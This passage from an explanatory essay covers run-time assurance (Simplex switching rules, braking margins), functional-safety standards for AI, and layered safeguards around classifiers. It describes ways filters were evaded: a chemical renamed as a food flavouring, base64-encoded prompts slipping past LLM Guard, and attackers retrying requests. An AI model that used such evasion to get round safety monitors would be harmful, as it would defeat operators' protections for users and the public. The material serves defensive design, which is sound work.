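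Written rules can still cause harm. Cloudflare's bot-detection software had a written limit of 200 features, which turned an oversized file into an outage. A rule can also become unsuitable without changing. After some years of inflation, a £500 cap blocks many more ordinary payments than it did at first.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

Aviation has the most developed version of the idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted a third order over the radio, an automatic system took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the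 ground.

Run-time assurance systems check a controller's commands during operation and override unsafe ones. The controller may be a person, as in the F-16, or a neural network. One reason to use them is that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. By the 3/n rule used earlier for false alarms, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers can instead prove that a simple controller works, provided their model of the aircraft is right.

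The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is one form of run-time assurance. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. In one common version, it works as follows:

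1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the system could be after one control interval if it carried out that command.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the system is stable again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time for this, because rapid switching back and forth can itself make a system unstable.

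The guarantee depends on two sets of states. The constraint set, C_A, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at the moment. The safe set, C_S, is a smaller set inside it, containing states from which the simple controller can avoid breaking a rule at any later time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it is in C_A, but it can't stop in time, so it is outside C_S. Under the simple controller, a system that starts in the safe set stays there:

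x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⟹ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀,

where x(t) is the state at time t. The rest of the argument is short. If the system starts in C_S, every command that the decision module lets through leaves it in C_S, and whenever the module refuses a command, the simple controller takes over from a state in C_S and keeps it there. The argument uses no facts about the complex controller, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

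For a car approaching an obstacle, the switching point can be calculated from the car's speed, its acceleration and braking limits, and the time between checks. A car moving at speed v and braking at a m/s² stops in v² / 2a metres, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a = 8. The simple controller has to take over earlier than this, because the complex controller might accelerate until the next check. If checks come every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes about 25.8 metres, so the rule must switch about 27.8 metres from the obstacle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this margin in general terms, as a reduction of the safe region based on how fast the state can change and how long each step lasts.

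On a wet road, the brakes might achieve only a = 4. The rule would still switch at 27.8 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 48 km/h. The program would behave as its designers proved it would, but the proof assumed a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. Designing for wet roads at all times would move the switching point to about 53.5 metres and make the car brake needlessly early in dry weather. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that how engineers characterise this region limits how good a switching rule they can design.

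The simple controller and the decision module must also run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts ran on one computer, a crash could stop them all.

### Switching rules that rely on learned perception

The braking rule depends on the distance to the obstacle. In a factory, a robot can measure this distance with a laser and compare it with its braking distance, which Ferreira and colleagues give as an example of a safety rule that is easy to write. On a city street, a car has to identify which objects around it are people, and cameras with neural networks are often the only way to do this. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors often take such perception for granted.

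If the network misses a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the braking rule may instead receive the distance to a parked van 100 metres away. The rule then lets the car continue, which is correct for that distance. Even if the rule is proven correct, the combined system can't stop for pedestrians more reliably than the network detects them, unless another sensor detects the ones it misses.

In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system that the car's maker, Volvo, had installed, and Uber's own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. These facts don't establish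 whether Volvo's system would have stopped the car in time, but they show that Uber disabled a safeguard built by a different company, which might have worked when Uber's own system failed.

The same dependence exists in software. If a chatbot passes flagged requests to a less capable model as a fallback, the requests that the classifier misses never reach that model.

One remedy is a cruder rule that uses a raw measurement, such as braking for any solid object within the stopping distance. The car would not need to recognise a pedestrian, but it would also brake for a drifting plastic bag. Ferreira and colleagues caution that safety rules based directly on raw sensor readings can be too conservative or even unusable. A workable compromise is to let learned perception handle ordinary driving and reserve the crude rule for the last few metres, where a needless stop does less harm than failing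 to detect a person. Braking that late may only reduce the speed of a collision, not prevent it.

### What the safety standards say

Engineers of industrial machinery and vehicles treat these questions as part of functional safety, which covers protective systems that must work correctly to prevent injury or environmental damage. The field's main international guidance on AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, according to *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of that document.

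TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but makes no automated decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the system but is not part of it in operation |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
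| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods of testing and design. When the report came out, no known methods reduced risk sufficiently for Class III. Deep learning models tend to fall into Class II or III. A Class III model therefore has an accepted route only at level D, where something other than the model provides the protection.

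A non-learned safeguard can change a classifier's level. If a camera with a neural network is the only thing that stops a machine when a worker comes close, the network is at level A1. If an interlock already gives enough protection and the network slows the machine early so that the interlock has to act less often, the network is at level C. The network still needs testing, but keeping the risk acceptable no longer depends on it.

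The report offers three ways to build a safer system around a learned component: a back-up that uses no AI, a supervisor that keeps outputs within limits, and several learned models that vote. Any one of these may be enough, so the report does not require a non-learned layer in every system. It also allows a monitor to be learned, if its designers can justify how independent it is. It warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that the component just imitates the limiter. For example, a fraud classifier would be of little use to a bank that capped transfers at £1.

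Ladkin explains that TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody has to comply with it, though courts may take such documents as evidence of good professional practice. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that an ordinary program consults for predictions. Ladkin argues that this description does not fit adaptive flight control, in which a neural network helps produce the commands that move an aircraft's control surfaces.

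The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements as well as guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, includes in its scope the use of non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. Reynolds & Moore (2026), a functional safety consultancy, still described the specification as a draft in the notice for a webinar on 30 June.

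Road vehicles have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how engineers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that can be inadequate even when nothing has broken. A drifted classifier is closer to the problems ISO 21448 covers, because its hardware and software may both be working as designed.

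Legal duties have meanwhile loosened for some machines. The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* reports that a 2026 amendment removed AI safety components in machinery from the direct high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the separate rules for machinery. The article gives the example of a forklift whose emergency brake depends on AI to recognise a person, the same weakness as in the car.

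Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, suggests in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that caution about AI may not remain the safer choice. He writes that people today would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI in a safety function, but that after some future accident he might have to explain why he had not used it.

### Harms that rules cannot describe

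Many harms have no distinguishing feature that a rule could detect. A chemistry student and a poisoner may use the same words, and a fraudster's message may look like one from a relative. A ban on every conversation that mentions a dangerous chemical would block the student, but the poisoner could try to get around it by calling the chemical a food flavouring, as attackers did in tests of Anthropic's filters. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues observe that engineers generally cannot specify precisely what counts as a violation in a deep learning system, so monitors have to rely on indirect measures.

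*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a comparison of misuse detectors from early 2025, illustrates how badly detection based on surface patterns can perform. It describes BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, and compares specialised products, including LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, with general language models simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The test used 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally between harmful, borderline and harmless, plus more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques.

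The general models did much better overall. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded prompts in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate jailbreaks, but caught nothing when the researchers encoded the prompts in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Some products reacted to the jailbreak wording and would flag even a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template.

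Most of these products are learned classifiers, so BELLS did not compare learned safeguards with written rules. Its results still bear on rules, because the products failed by matching surface patterns, and a list of banned phrases can only match surface patterns. BELLS also covered only a handful of products, some of which were built to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful content in general. The false positive rate on harmless prompts determined half of the overall score, so a filter that flagged nothing would still have received half the maximum score.

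Stronger models have since replaced the general models, and the main practical objection, the extra computation, has weakened too. A reader of the BELLS article pointed out that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the computation, but Claude's self-assessments, described earlier, add less than 2%.

Another BELLS result supports using written rules, though in a different role. The researchers checked whether each model's responses matched its own classification of the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts and Mistral Large on more than half, either answering prompts they had labelled harmful or refusing ones they had labelled benign. A program that blocks every prompt the model labels harmful would prevent the first kind of inconsistency, though it would not help the model recognise harm.

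### Known images and new ones

Lists work best when the same harmful item appears repeatedly. Websites that look for child sexual abuse images compare each upload with a database of images that investigators have confirmed. The database stores a hash of each image, a short string of bits calculated from the file, so the website does not need to hold the images.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it recognises only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses an image. The program reports a match if the two hashes differ in at most t bits, where people choose t. The result is a threshold with the same trade-off as a classifier's. Suppose the hashes have 64 bits and those of unrelated images are random. The probability that two of them differ in at most t bits is

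p(t) = Σₖ₌₀ᵗ C(64, k) / 2⁶⁴.

Comparing a million harmless uploads a day with a list of a million images takes 10¹² comparisons a day. This would produce about one false match every two days at t = 5 and about 10,000 a day at t = 10. Real images are not random, so an operator has to measure the rate on actual uploads, but the calculation shows that a non-learned detector also needs a calibrated threshold.

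A match means the upload is almost certainly a known image, so lists can have much higher precision than a classifier. But an image that nobody has reported is not on the list. If fraudulent or abusive material changes quickly, the list becomes outdated unless someone keeps adding to it. Suppose 1,000 abusive images arrive each day, and a classifier examines every image that the list does not match. The table shows how many abusive images both miss, assuming the classifier detects old and new images equally well.

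| Share of abusive images on the list | Healthy classifier | Detection rate of 75% | Failed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 38 | 200 | 800 |
| 60% | 19 | 100 | 400 |

A list that covers 60% of the images removes 60% of the misses in every column. If people then began to generate new images with AI and the list's coverage fell to 20%, misses would double, although neither the list nor the classifier had changed. A written rule's detection rate can therefore drift, as a classifier's can. The operator should track the share of confirmed abusive images that were on the list. A steady fall in that share is a reason to update the list more often and rely on it less.

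### When a non-learned layer is worth adding

The strongest case is one in which the operator could not bear the loss from a complete failure of the classifier. Let N be the number of harmful attempts a day, D the number of days the operator needs to notice and respond to a complete failure, and L the largest total loss it can accept. A cap c on the loss from each attempt must then satisfy

c ≤ L / (N × D).

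If the bank can absorb £1,000,000 and needs seven days, the cap must be £143 or lower. If planted tests and a practised response cut this to two days, the cap can rise to £500. Faster health monitoring allows a higher cap, which fewer honest customers will reach. With the £500 cap, a fall in detection to 75% would take eight days to cost £1,000,000, which gives the health monitor more time to find this less obvious fault.

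Permissions matter for the same reason when an AI agent can take actions that nobody can undo. An agent whose job is to summarise a company's records can do it just as well without permission to delete them. A classifier that checks each command for signs of danger would be a poor substitute for removing that permission, since one missed command could destroy the records. When the job does require deletion, waiting a few days before making it permanent would give people time to reverse a mistake.

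When the operator could bear the losses, a non-learned layer is useful if it stops a good share of the harm with little disruption to legitimate users. Lists of known images usually do this. A cap that stops 30,000 legitimate payments a day may not, if the classifier is healthy and fraud is rare. The bank should compare the fraud losses the cap prevents with the cost of blocking legitimate payments, using its own figures for the size of fraudulent and legitimate transfers.

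Non-learned safeguards help least when the harm lies in the content of an answer. A chatbot can do the damage in one reply by giving usable instructions for a weapon, and no length limit would reliably make that reply safe. The operator can restrict who has access to the dangerous capability, as OpenAI does by verifying the identity of security professionals, or leave it out of the product. But learned classifiers and people still have to recognise harmful requests from those who keep access.

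A limit on attempts can slow attackers down. If each harmful request has a 4.7% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has a 1 − 0.953¹⁵ = 51% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of five attempts reduces this to 21%. An attacker with three accounts can still make 15 attempts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the checks on opening new accounts.
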